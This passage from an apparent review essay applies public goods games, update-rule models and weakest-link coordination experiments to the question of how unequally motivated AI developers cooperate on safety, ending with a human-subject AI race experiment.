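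With the average risk fixed at 50 percent, groups failed more often as the gap in risk between the two halves widened. Agents at high risk contributed more, but never enough to offset the drop in contributions from agents at low risk. Success fell most steeply when half the agents faced certain disaster and the other half faced no risk.

A smaller gap often did no harm. When Merhej and colleagues set the risk for half the agents 10 percentage points above the average and for the other half 10 points below, it made little or no difference as long as the average risk was at least 30 percent. At an average of 10 percent, the same gap clearly reduced success. The likely reason is that the lower-risk half then faces no risk at all, and an agent prefers that everyone contributes rather than nobody only if its own risk is above about 9 percent. At an average of 50 percent, the lower-risk half still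 faces a 40 percent risk and has plenty to lose. The size of the gap therefore matters less than whether it leaves some agents with almost no reason to contribute.

The agents in this model differ in how likely they are to suffer the disaster. Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk Perception*, studied agents that face the same risk but perceive it differently, and found that this can also reduce cooperation. Developers could likewise be unequally motivated if they are equally exposed to a catastrophe but disagree about how likely it is.

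### When the game repeats

Players who meet repeatedly can punish those who withhold contributions. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied repeated public goods games in which players differ in their endowments (the amount each can contribute in a round), their productivity and how much they benefit. They asked when everyone can keep contributing their full endowment without anyone gaining by stopping. Under the harshest strategy, called Grim, a player contributes until somebody withholds, then never contributes again. They prove that if Grim cannot sustain full cooperation, no other strategy can.

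Under Grim, a player compares what it saves by withholding now with the contributions from others that it would lose in the next round, multiplied by the probability that there is a next round. In the public goods game, each of the four developers gets back 50 cents for every dollar that any of them contributes. A developer that withholds a dollar saves 50 cents and loses $1.50 in the next round, so full cooperation can last if the probability of another round is at least one third.

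If D gets back only 30 cents and the other three get about 57 cents each, a dollar still brings $2 to the group. D then saves 70 cents by withholding a dollar and loses 90 cents in the next round, so the probability of another round has to be at least 78 percent. For the others, 25 percent would be enough. If D gets back 25 cents or less, full cooperation cannot last however often the game repeats. Hauser and colleagues derive the general condition, which shows that when endowments are equal, whether full cooperation is possible depends on the player who benefits least.

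This is closer to a weakest link than anything in the epidemic model, even though contributions simply add up. But it applies only to cooperation by all four developers. D can stop the other three from cooperating only if they insist on including it. If A, B and C ignore D and punish only one another, each saves 43 cents by withholding and loses $1.13 in the next round, so their cooperation can last if the probability of another round is above about 38 percent.

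Hauser and colleagues also show that one inequality can offset another. In one of their examples, three players receive 10, 30 and 60 percent of the benefit from the pool. Full cooperation fails if their endowments are equal, but it can last if the player who benefits most has four fifths of the total endowment and the player who benefits least has none, and so has nothing to withhold. The player with no endowment would have good reason to refuse this change, because it ends up with a payoff of 0.15 of the total endowment, whereas it could have kept a third if endowments were equal and nobody contributed.

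Productivity, meaning how much the group gains from a player's dollar, works differently. In another example, three players multiply their contributions by 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1. If there is a 50 percent chance of another round, full cooperation can last when endowments are equal, and it gives each player about 0.61. Giving four fifths of the total endowment to the most productive player and the rest to the second raises this to 0.87 for everyone, including the player left with nothing to contribute. But if one player holds almost everything, cooperation fails because the others have too little to withhold as a punishment. Hubner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, also conclude that more productive players should have larger endowments, but by a smaller margin if the aim is to make cooperation resilient rather than to maximise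 the group's welfare.

### Unequal connections and contributions

Well-connected players can increase cooperation even without an epidemic to motivate them. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) cites a 2008 result in which socially diverse populations cooperated more than uniform ones over a wide range of conditions. In that model, players on a network take part in different numbers of public goods games, and the effect is strongest when each cooperator spends the same total however many games it plays. If that total is one dollar, a player with three neighbours puts 25 cents into each of four pools, while a hub with 19 neighbours puts 5 cents into each of 20.

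A cooperative hub collects from many pools while contributing only once, so it can earn a lot, and its neighbours copy it. A hub that defects also earns a lot at first, but when its neighbours copy it, they stop contributing to the pools it collects from, and its earnings fall. Cooperation spreads because the most visible players earn a lot by cooperating. This result again depends on players copying one another.

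Differences in the size of contributions have less predictable effects. In *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Flores, Vainstein and colleagues (2023) placed 10,000 players on a lattice. Half began as defectors and half as cooperators. In one set of runs, cooperators contributed 0.5, 1 or 2 units. A player who copied a neighbour also copied the size of that neighbour's contribution.

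Small contributors behaved like free riders towards large ones when there were no defectors, but when defectors were present, the large contributors harmed the small ones. When everyone who cooperated gave 2 units, cooperation survived only if r was above about 4.8. In a mixed population, large contributors could survive slightly below that value, but only beside small contributors, whose numbers they reduced. Flores and colleagues compare this to parasitism.

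Up to r = 5, the mixed population had more cooperators than one in which all cooperators gave 2 units, but fewer than one in which they all gave 0.5. The best contribution was about 0.4 on a square lattice, because smaller payoffs make copying more random and some randomness helps cooperators there. On a triangular lattice, larger contributions were better, and small ones died out without harming cooperation.

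These comparisons count how many players cooperate, not how much they contribute. If 60 percent of players give 0.5 units each, they supply less in total than 20 percent who give 2 units each. A count of developers with a safety programme would have the same weakness.

### What differs, and which way it pushes

| What differs | Source | Effect on cooperation | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
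| Number of contacts | Noori and colleagues | Raises it | Hubs are also the most exposed to the disease |
| Number of games | 2008 result described by Foster and colleagues | Raises it | Strongest when each cooperator spends a fixed total |
| Cost of infection | Noori and colleagues | Lowers it | Players copy neighbours who earn more |
| Risk of disaster | Merhej and colleagues | Lowers it, or hardly changes it | Whether some players have almost nothing to lose |
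| Benefit from the pool | Hauser and colleagues | Makes full cooperation harder | Equal endowments |
| Productivity and endowment | Hauser and colleagues | Either | Whether more productive players have more to give |
| Size of contribution | Flores and colleagues | Either | The comparison case and the lattice |

Unequal motivation does harm in all three models used to study it. But in the earlier example of four developers under the sum rule, it raised total effort from 5 to 8. Efforts are added together in the example and in all three models, so the way they combine cannot explain the different results.

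A more likely explanation is that most of the models limit how much one player can do. Under the sum rule, A could choose any level of effort, so it supplied all 8 units itself and the low motivation of the others did not matter. In the epidemic, a person either takes the precaution or does not, so someone with twice as much to lose cannot make up for a neighbour who does not take it. Merhej and colleagues' agents can give no more than a tenth of their wealth, and Hauser and colleagues' players no more than their endowment. Where such a limit exists and most players already contribute, making players less equal reduces contributions from the least motivated and adds few from the most motivated.

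## How participants revise their choices

Unequal motivation does harm in these models partly because there are limits on how much one player can give, but the way players choose may also contribute. People in the epidemic model copy neighbours who earn more, without considering whether the same choice would suit them. A company might instead estimate how a choice would change its own profits. The method a player uses to revise its choice is called its update rule, and the same game can end very differently under different rules.

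### Four ways to revise a choice

In the earlier public goods game with four developers, each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every developer. A, B and C have each contributed $100 million and D has contributed nothing, so the first three are each $50 million better off and D is $150 million better off. A can now revise its choice.

Under imitation, A looks at another developer and may copy it. Most models set the probability with the Fermi function:

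probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead))

The lead is the other developer's payoff minus A's own, and β is A's sensitivity to payoffs. If β is zero, A copies the other developer with a probability of 50 percent, whatever the lead. If β is very large, A copies anyone who earns more and nobody who earns less. D leads A by $100 million, so with β = 1 per $100 million, A copies D with a probability of 73 percent. If D compared its payoff with A's instead, it would copy A with a probability of 27 percent.

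Under introspection, A compares its payoff with what it would have earned if it had made the other choice and everyone else had kept theirs. *Introspection dynamics* (Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe, 2022) proposed this rule for games between unequal players. A would have earned $100 million by withholding, instead of $50 million. For that gain, the same formula gives a 62 percent probability of switching. Imitation makes the gain from withholding look twice as large as it is, because the payoffs of both A and D include returns from A's own contribution.

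Under best response, A picks whichever option pays most given what the others are doing, so it withholds for certain. Introspection approaches this behavior as β grows. Couto and Pal (2023) prove in *Introspection Dynamics in Asymmetric Multiplayer Games* that when players have only two options, introspection is identical to a standard version of best response with random errors.

A developer with foresight also considers what the others will do next. If B and C would stop contributing once A stopped, A would end up with nothing instead of $50 million, so it keeps contributing. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* describes a model that captures part of this effect, although its players don't predict anything. Each of the two unequal players chooses a plan that sets how much to give after each possible contribution by the other, and uses introspection to compare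 plans over twenty rounds. A plan that leads the other player to give less will tend to score badly.

| Update rule | What the player compares | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Its payoff with another player's | The other player's choice and payoff |
| Introspection | Its payoff with that of one alternative | What the alternative would have paid, with the others unchanged |
| Best response | The payoffs of all its options | The same, for every option |
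| Foresight | Outcomes after the others have reacted | How the others will react |

Imitation requires the least of a player, which is one reason to use it in a model of people who know little about an epidemic. But it is riskier when players differ. Fu and Ramazi (2020), in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, give the example of firms that add or drop a product feature each season because the firm with the largest market share did so. They ask whether it is rational to copy someone whose payoffs differ from one's own, but answer only that firms, scholars and others do it anyway.

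Many models also fix one rule for everyone. In the epidemic model, a person who loses 9 from an infection and one who loses 1 follow the same copying formula, with the same sensitivity, throughout. Noori and colleagues' finding that unequal costs lower cooperation is therefore a result about populations of imitators.

### Copying people who have less to lose

Imitation can mislead participants in the epidemic model. Suppose an infected cooperator with an illness cost of 9 compares itself with an infected defector in the same group whose illness cost is 1. Both receive the same share of the pool, so the defector's payoff is 9 higher. Only 1 of that difference comes from not contributing. The other 8 comes from the defector's milder illness, which the cooperator cannot acquire by copying the defector's behaviour.

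By defecting, the cooperator would immediately save only the 0.7 net cost of contributing, and would then face a higher risk of infection. Yet with β = 1, it has a 99.99 percent chance of copying the defector, compared with 73 percent if both had the same illness cost. Noori and colleagues add up payoffs over every group a person belongs to, so for two people with five groups each, illness alone creates a payoff difference of 40.

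This need not favour defection. If an infected defector with a cost of 9 compares itself with an infected cooperator with a cost of 1, the cooperator's payoff is 7 higher, and the defector copies it with a probability of 99.9 percent, compared with 27 percent if their costs were equal. Others therefore tend to copy people with mild illnesses, whether those people cooperate or defect. This harms cooperation only if people with mild illnesses defect more often than others.

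There is some reason to think that they do. An infected person's comparisons with healthy neighbours depend on how much the infection hurts, and healthy neighbours are more likely to be cooperators. Here are the copying probabilities within a single group, again with β = 1:

| Illness cost | Infected defector copies a healthy cooperator | Infected cooperator copies a healthy defector |
|---|---|---|
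| 1 | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 9 | 99.97% | 99.995% |
| Average of 1 and 9 | 75% | 94% |

An infected defector with a cost of 5 almost always copies a healthy cooperator. If half of these defectors have a cost of 1 and half a cost of 9 instead, the average probability of copying falls by 23 percentage points, because those with a cost of 9 can hardly become more likely to switch and so can't offset the drop among those with a cost of 1. The probability of switching from cooperation to defection falls by only 6 points. This fits Noori and colleagues' explanation that people with little to lose remain defectors. However, when payoffs add up over five groups, it is mostly people with a cost of about 1 or less who are reluctant to switch to cooperation, and they make up roughly a tenth of the population when costs range evenly from 0 to 10.

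Unequal costs could lower cooperation because some people have less reason to take precautions, or because others see them do well and attribute it to defecting rather than to a milder illness. Noori and colleagues do not separate these two effects, and which one matters more can't be determined from the payoffs alone.

A simple change to the model would help tell them apart. The model could add a person's illness cost to their payoff whenever they are healthy, instead of subtracting it whenever they are infected. This would raise each person's payoff by a constant, their own illness cost, so nobody's reasons for taking precautions would change. But the infected defector in the first example would be ahead of the infected cooperator by 1 instead of 9. The people who look most successful would be healthy people with high illness costs, who are probably cooperators more often than most. If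 unequal costs lowered cooperation in the original version but not in this one, the result would depend on whether the model counts illness as a loss or health as a gain.

A more direct test would keep the original payoffs and the rest of the simulation the same, but have each person recalculate a neighbour's payoff using their own illness cost. An infected person with a cost of 9 would still see a healthy cooperator as 8 ahead, but would no longer envy a neighbour for a mild illness. If cooperation fell as much as before, envy of mild illnesses would not be the cause. Counting cooperators with low and high costs separately would also show whether motivated people cut back.

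Replacing imitation with introspection would not work as a test, because the epidemic would no longer give anyone a reason to cooperate, and the model was meant to study that motive. Under introspection, people compare their payoffs from cooperating and defecting one step ahead, with everything else held fixed, including their health. An infected person loses the same amount to illness either way, so the loss doesn't affect the comparison. Everyone therefore gains 0.7 per group by defecting, whether an infection would reduce their payoff by 1 or 9.

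The burden of illness would matter again if people looked further ahead and weighed the burden of the precaution against the infections it prevents. Low motivation would then do harm only through people's own decisions and the resulting infections.

### A ceiling on imitation

Imitation can mislead players even when they all value the good equally. Suppose the four developers' safety work becomes so productive that r = 6. Each dollar contributed then returns $1.50 to every developer, so contributing pays for itself. If A, B and C contribute $100 million each and D withholds, the pool of $300 million becomes $1.8 billion, and each developer's share is $450 million. A, B and C each net $350 million after their contributions, while D keeps the full $450 million.

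D would earn more by contributing, $500 million, but it already earns more than anyone else, so if it chooses by imitation it has nobody to copy. A sees that D earns $100 million more than it does and is tempted to withhold too. Each developer that copies D in this way lowers its own payoff, and A's would fall from $350 million to $300 million.

In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster and colleagues prove that this problem keeps the long-run average share of cooperators at or below one half under a broad class of rules that compare players with one another. The class includes Fermi imitation and the Moran process, in which a randomly chosen player must copy another's choice, and players with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. The proof assumes that every player can meet every other, that each chooses between two actions, and that every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever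 both are present. It also assumes that players occasionally pick an action at random, with equal chances for each.

The argument compares the real process with an imaginary one in which everybody always earns the same. Defectors are more attractive to imitate in the real process, so at every point a move towards cooperation is at most as likely as in the imaginary process, and a move towards defection is at least as likely. The imaginary process is symmetric between the two actions, so its long-run average share of cooperators is one half. If two copies of it use the same random draws, the copy that starts with more cooperators never falls behind the other. The real process therefore never has more cooperators than the imaginary one if it starts with no more and uses the same draws, so its long-run average is at most one half.

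In the public goods game, all players receive the same share of the pool, so a defector's payoff exceeds a cooperator's by exactly the amount the cooperator contributed, whatever the multiplier r. Under Fermi imitation, making safety work more productive therefore has no effect on how many players contribute.

Foster and colleagues checked the result for groups of two to eight players who contribute different amounts. They varied r, the size of the contributions, the players' sensitivity and the rate of random choices, which gave 28,000 cases for each of three rules:

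| Rule | Cases with more than half cooperating, r below N | Cases with more than half cooperating, r above N |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi imitation | 0% | 0% |
| Moran process | 0% | 0% |
| Introspection | 0% | 90% |

The remaining 10 percent of introspection cases above N probably have a sensitivity of zero, because players who ignore their payoffs cooperate half the time. Simulations with up to 100 players gave the same pattern. Introspection lets players notice when contributing is in their interest, but they still mostly defect when it is not, so they are no more generous than players who imitate.

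The ceiling does not apply to the epidemic model, because a healthy cooperator can earn more than an infected defector and people copy only their neighbours on a network. It may also fail in the public goods game if developers value the pool differently. Suppose each dollar contributed is worth $1.20 to each of A, B and C but only 30 cents to D. If A, B and C contribute $100 million each, they each gain $260 million, while D gains $90 million without contributing. If D imitates higher earners, it would want to contribute too, although doing so would leave it $70 million worse off.

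Low motivation can thus have opposite effects among imitators. Unmotivated people in the epidemic lose little, so they look successful and others copy them, whereas the unmotivated developer in this game gains little, so it looks unsuccessful and copies the others. Researchers who model developers as imitators have to justify which of these two payoff assumptions they use.

### When players follow different rules

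Real groups may contain both imitators and players who work out their own interests. Foster and colleagues modeled a group of eight in which some players imitated others through the Moran process and the rest used introspection. When r was above eight, adding enough introspective players raised average cooperation above one half, and more were needed when the imitators responded more strongly to payoffs. When r was below eight, introspective players lowered cooperation because they noticed that contributing reduced their own payoff.

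Researchers have begun to vary the rules for revising choices in other ways. In *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026), players differ in how many neighbours they consult and in how much weight they give their own payoff, which some may ignore completely and others rely on heavily. In *When groups attract* (2026), players copy both a role model's behaviour and its way of choosing whom to imitate, so the rules spread along with cooperation or defection.

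When players follow different rules, the group may never settle. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (2022) describes some populations of imitators and best-responders with several equilibria and others with none. Unequal payoffs alone can have a similar effect. Fu and Ramazi simulated 100 players who had four different sets of payoffs and all copied the highest earner. Starting from the same 35 cooperators, the population sometimes reached an equilibrium and sometimes kept swinging between 37 and 63 cooperators, depending only on the order in which players revised. They traced such swings to players who do best by choosing the opposite of what most others choose.

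Players can also share a rule but differ in how closely they follow their payoffs. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) studies pairs of introspective players who differ in this sensitivity. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives the higher payoff, the more sensitive player defects more often and earns more. The result can reverse in a game where one contributor is enough, which resembles the best-shot rule.

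In their example, a player that contributes alone earns 0.1 and its partner earns 1.5. If neither contributes, both earn zero. A lone contributor with a sensitivity of 2 responds only weakly to the difference between 0.1 and zero, so when it reconsiders, it stops contributing with a probability of 45 percent. A partner with a sensitivity of 16 then starts contributing with a probability of about 83 percent. The less sensitive player now earns 1.5, and because contributing again would reduce that to 1, the probability that it does so is only about 27 percent. Couto and colleagues find that the less sensitive player ends up with the higher payoff. The party that responds most reliably to incentives can therefore end up doing most of the contributing, even if both gain equally from the good.

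### When each player consults only its own return

In the linear public goods game, an unmotivated developer does not change what the others gain by contributing. Couto and Pal call games with this property additive. They prove that in these games, under introspection, each player's choice is statistically independent of everyone else's in the long run.

In one example, each of three players can add 2 to the pool by contributing. Contributing costs 1 for two of the players and 1.5 for the third. With β = 1, the first two contribute 41.7 percent of the time and the third 30.3 percent. If the third player's cost were also 1, it would contribute 41.7 percent of the time too, and the other two would not change. Its low motivation therefore lowers the average from 41.7 to 37.9 percent only by reducing its own contributions.

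Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, extend the result to players who sometimes choose at random and who differ in sensitivity. If random choices are rare enough to ignore, a player's long-run probability of contributing is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β × contribution × (1 − return)))

A player's return is the amount it gets back from each dollar it contributes. In the model, this equals the player's own multiplier divided by N. The same formula holds if players instead value a common pool differently, because the other players' contributions still cancel out. A player contributes more than half the time if its return is above a dollar and less than half the time if it is below. A larger contribution or greater sensitivity moves this frequency further from one half.

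The formula also shows when unequal returns raise the average. Plotted against the return, p forms an S-shaped curve. Below one dollar, the curve gets steeper as the return rises, so raising one player's return increases the average more than lowering another's by the same amount reduces it. Above one dollar, the curve flattens, so lowering a return has the larger effect.

For example, let each developer contribute $100 million with β = 5 per $100 million. In the unequal group, half the developers have a return 40 cents below the average and half have one 40 cents above it:

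| Average return per dollar | Average probability of contributing, equal group | Average probability of contributing, unequal group |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 8% | 19% |
| $1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| $1.50 | 92% | 81% |

In the first row, the developers with a return of 90 cents contribute 38 percent of the time, which more than offsets the fact that those with a return of 10 cents almost never contribute. In the last row, the more motivated half's probability of contributing can rise only from 92 to 99 percent, while the less motivated half's drops to 62 percent.

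This mean-preserving spread puts equal numbers of players the same distance above and below the average. Any such spread helps if the average return is below a dollar and hurts if it is above. A lopsided spread that crosses one dollar can help or hurt. The size of the effect also depends on sensitivity, β. If β is very large, players follow their interests almost perfectly, and inequality matters only when it moves someone's return across one dollar. At an average return of $1.50, for example, all the developers in the unequal group would still contribute.

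The usual public goods game, where r is below N, corresponds to the first row, so greater inequality would tend to increase cooperation there. Noori and colleagues, in contrast, found that unequal illness costs were harmful. Safety work that mostly pays for itself through sales and avoided fines belongs in the last row. Unmotivated developers lower the average there, but even then they give the others no reason to contribute less.

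### When one refusal spreads

Foster and colleagues note that their result does not cover games such as the stag hunt, in which contributing is worthwhile only if the other player contributes too. The weakest-link rule produces games of this kind. Suppose each of four developers either meets a safety standard, at a cost of 1, or does not. Each developer gets a benefit of 6 if all four meet the standard, and no benefit otherwise.

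When all four meet the standard, each is 5 better off. If D's cost rises to 7, D gains by dropping out, because 7 is more than the benefit of 6. A, B and C then pay 1 each and get no benefit. Under best response, each of them drops out at its next opportunity, and all four end at zero.

Full compliance can collapse even if D does not refuse outright. Suppose D's cost rises only to 4, so that it still gains 2 when everyone complies. Full compliance would last if players never made mistakes, but introspective players sometimes make a choice that leaves them worse off. With β = 3, D has a 0.25 percent chance of dropping out each time it reconsiders, compared with less than one in a million when its cost was 1. Once D is out, each other developer that reconsiders before D returns has a 95 percent chance of dropping out. Recovery is much harder, because the first developers to come back bear the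 cost of complying but get no benefit until all four comply.

Couto and Pal's results let us calculate how often the group complies in the long run. Because the developers benefit equally, this game has a potential of the kind Carlsson and Ganslandt used. The potential is 6 if everyone complies and 0 otherwise, minus the total cost to those who comply. Under introspection, the long-run probability of each combination of choices is proportional to e^(β × potential).

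| Costs of A, B, C and D | All four comply | A complies |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 1, 1, 1, 4 | 4% | 9% |
| 1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75 | 5% | 5% |

A's own cost and benefit are the same in the first two rows, but A goes from almost always complying to almost never complying. The linear game lacked this effect on other players.

The last row complicates the weakest-link explanation. It has the same total cost as the second row, spread evenly, and compliance is about as rare. When β is high, full compliance prevails if the four costs add up to less than 6 and collapses if they add up to more. D's higher cost reduces compliance because it raises the total, not because D is less motivated than the rest. Lowering D's cost back to 1 would restore full compliance, but so would a large enough reduction shared among all four.

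Foresight could also prevent the collapse when D's cost is 4. Suppose that D drops out by mistake, and A, B and C keep complying because they expect it to return. Each loses 1 per round while waiting and gains 5 per round once D is back. D has good reason to return, since rejoining them would bring it a net gain of 2. If D's cost is 7, waiting achieves nothing, and the other three can restore compliance only by making it worthwhile for D. Paying D slightly more than 1 per round would be enough, and the three would together gain 15 per round before the payment.

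## Experiments with people and language models

Paying a reluctant developer to rejoin the others helps only if its reluctance is holding the group back. In the best-known experiment on the weakest-link rule, large groups failed even though every player had the same costs and benefits.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked students at Texas A&M University to choose an effort from 1 to 7 over a series of rounds, without talking. After each round, the students learned the lowest effort in their group. Each student's payoff in dollars was

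payoff = 0.60 + 0.20 × lowest effort − 0.10 × own effort

| Own effort | Payoff if the lowest is 7 | Payoff if the lowest is 4 | Payoff if the lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Any effort level from 1 to 7 is a Nash equilibrium if all the students choose it, and they would all have earned the most at 7. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that first choices varied widely in groups of 14 to 16 students, and that effort then fell. Within ten rounds, 72 percent of the students had reached an effort of 1, which was the most common final choice in every group.

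The students understood the game. When the researchers made effort free, 84 percent chose 7 immediately, and 96 percent had reached it by the fifth round. After the researchers restored the cost, 84 percent dropped to 1 within five rounds.

The students lacked confidence in one another, and as with the four equal developers, the confidence needed grows with the size of the group. Suppose a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. With a single partner, the student needs to be 50 percent confident that the partner will choose 7 to justify choosing 7 too. In a group of 16, the student needs to be about 95 percent confident in each of the other fifteen. Once the lowest effort is 1, a student at 4 gains 30 cents by dropping to 1 as well.

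The potential that Carlsson and Ganslandt used to choose between equilibria gives the right prediction here. For N players at a common effort x, it equals (0.20 − 0.10 × N) × x plus a constant. With three or more players, it is highest at the lowest effort. With two players, it is the same at every effort level, so it favours none. If effort is free, it is highest at 7.

### Why pairs did better

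Van Huyck and colleagues also had students play in pairs, with the same payoffs. Effort showed no clear trend when partners changed every round, but 90 percent of the students reached 7 within seven rounds when partners stayed together. Small group size was therefore not enough on its own to produce high effort. A student with a permanent partner can choose 7 for a few rounds, accept a small loss and wait for the partner to follow. If partners change every round, any later increase in the partner's effort benefits somebody else.

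This helps explain why Harrison and Hirshleifer reached a more hopeful conclusion at about the same time. Their experiments strongly confirmed that when players move in turn, they free ride least under the weakest-link rule. When players moved simultaneously, they made only partial progress towards the best outcome. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt point out that the confirmation came from games with two players. When two players move in turn, the second sees the first's effort and has no one else's to guess.

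The two experiments also measured different things. Even when the weakest-link rule removes the temptation to free ride, group members may still be unable to trust each other.

There are more than two leading AI developers but fewer than 14. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of these experiments, reports that other researchers have reproduced the collapse in groups of 6 to 14. Not knowing how much effort is enough makes matters worse. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) compared the sum and weakest-link rules when a group had to reach a threshold but did not know exactly where it was. The uncertainty did more damage under the weakest-link rule, because nobody could compensate for one person's low contribution.

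### When costs differ

Brandts, Cooper and Fatas (2006) tested unequal motivation directly in *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs*. Students at the University of Valencia played employees of a firm in fixed groups of four, and chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours in each of 30 rounds. Each started with 200 points, paid a personal cost for every hour, and received a bonus for every hour of the group's lowest effort. The bonus was 8 points per hour in the first ten rounds and 14 after that.

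Costs averaged 7 in every group, but the researchers spread them differently, so each unequal group was a mean-preserving spread of the equal one:

| Costs of the four players | Average lowest effort, rounds 11–20 | Average lowest effort, rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| 1, 9, 9, 9 | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| 5, 5, 9, 9 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 5, 5, 5, 13 | 12.7 | 17.3 |

In the first ten rounds, a player with a cost of 9 or 13 lost by making any effort, even if everyone else matched it. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was zero in all 61 unequal groups, as the theory predicts when one member refuses to make an effort. The lowest effort was also zero in 16 of the 19 equal groups, whose members could all have gained by working together. Their cost was 7 and the bonus was 8, so the gain was too small to justify the risk.

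After the bonus rose to 14, even the player with a cost of 13 would gain if everyone worked more. But the gain was only one point an hour, so that player needed to be about 98 percent confident that each of the other three would work more, compared with 71 percent for a player with a cost of 5. Brandts and colleagues found that lone high-cost players pulled the others down at first. The high-cost players' average effort fell in the round after the bonus increase, when the low-cost players needed them to follow.

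Even so, the least motivated player did not reliably determine how well a group did. The groups with costs of 1, 9, 9, 9 and 5, 5, 9, 9 had the same highest cost, but the first did about as well as the equal groups and the second did worse. The differences were also modest. In rounds 11 to 20, only the 5, 5, 9, 9 groups had a significantly lower minimum than the equal groups, and only by a lenient statistical standard. In the last ten rounds, none of the differences was significant, because a pause to announce that the bonus would stay at 14 had given the struggling groups a fresh start.

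The most motivated players did not lead either. The players most likely to make a large jump in effort were those who shared their cost with the most group members. Brandts and colleagues had expected low-cost players to move first, since they risked least. When the bonus rose, 45 percent of players who were alone in their cost jumped by at least 20 hours, compared with 63 percent of those in equal groups. People may find it easier to predict others who face the same choice. Cost mattered afterwards, when high-cost players were slower to follow someone else's lead.

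By round 20, the average minimum was 4 hours in groups where nobody made such a jump and 24 hours in groups where three players did. So a single enthusiastic member could do little, but three could often get the fourth to follow.

Results under the sum rule depend on how much the less motivated player controls. When people played Hauser and colleagues' repeated public goods game, groups did best if the more productive players also had larger endowments, and cooperation quickly broke down if the more productive players had smaller ones. Hauser and colleagues illustrate the second case with one player who has 25 units and a productivity of 1.9 and another who has 75 units and a productivity of 1.3.

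The two players split the pool, so the first gets back 0.95 of each unit it contributes and the second, who is less productive, gets back 0.65. By withholding everything, the second player saves about 26 units and risks losing about 24 in the next round, so the threat of retaliation is too weak to sustain full cooperation however long the game lasts. If they swapped endowments, the second player would save about 9 units and risk losing 71, so it would have far more to lose from a breakdown in cooperation even though its motivation would be just as weak.

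In an experiment on preventing dangerous climate change, Waichman (2019) found that groups whose members faced different losses succeeded more often than groups of equals. Differences in wealth, alone or combined with differences in losses, had no significant effect. The effect of unequal losses alone was the opposite of what Merhej and colleagues found in simulated agents whose risks differed widely. One possible reason is that people can see who has most to lose and tacitly agree that those members should give more.

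### What restored high effort

Devetag and Ortmann list more than a dozen changes that raise effort in these games, and conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception outside the laboratory. One of the simplest changes is to let players communicate. In some experiments, each player could send the message "I intend to play" followed by a number. The messages were free and not binding, but they helped groups reach the best outcome quickly.

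Such promises are believable in Van Huyck and colleagues' game because a student who plans to choose 1 earns 70 cents whatever the others do, so gains nothing by misleading them. Developers, however, may gain by misleading each other. A company that plans to race benefits if its rivals slow down, so it has a reason to promise caution it does not intend to exercise.

Paying to play can make intentions more credible. Researchers completely overcame the failure by auctioning places in the game or charging a fixed price for them. Someone who pays a dollar for a round has no reason to choose 1, which earns at most 70 cents, and the other players can work that out.

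Large groups can also be built up from small ones, which find it easier to coordinate. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) started with small groups and added people who knew the group's history. Some of the groups kept their effort high as they became large, although no large group in earlier experiments had coordinated efficiently from the start. Weber lowered each payoff from the Texas experiment by 40 cents, so a newcomer who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents.

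Players can build such groups themselves if they can choose their partners. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, people could leave their group or merge it with another, and larger groups offered higher rewards. Most communities ended up with large groups that made efficient choices. Small groups first established a habit of maximum effort and did not panic when someone occasionally fell short. Initial doubters later changed their minds.

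Leaving works because it separates a group from the low effort of outsiders. Careful developers could likewise exclude outsiders from shared research or a joint safety label, but they could not separate themselves from a catastrophe that harms everyone. Most of these remedies address doubts about what others will do, so they would not have given the Valencia students with costs of 9 or 13 a reason to work while the bonus was 8.

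### People in an AI race

Unlike developers, the players in these experiments did not compete for a prize. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a prize in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and earned it 1.4 points more, whatever the rival did.

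The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The leader won 100 points, and if the companies tied, each got 50. A company that won or tied then risked losing everything it had earned. Its risk was its share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, each company ends with 59 points if both always choose safe. If one makes a single unsafe choice, it wins by half a step but has a 10 percent chance of losing its earnings. It then averages 99 points and leaves the rival with 8.6. If the rival also makes one unsafe choice, they tie and each averages 54. Matching an unsafe move can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who dislikes risk.

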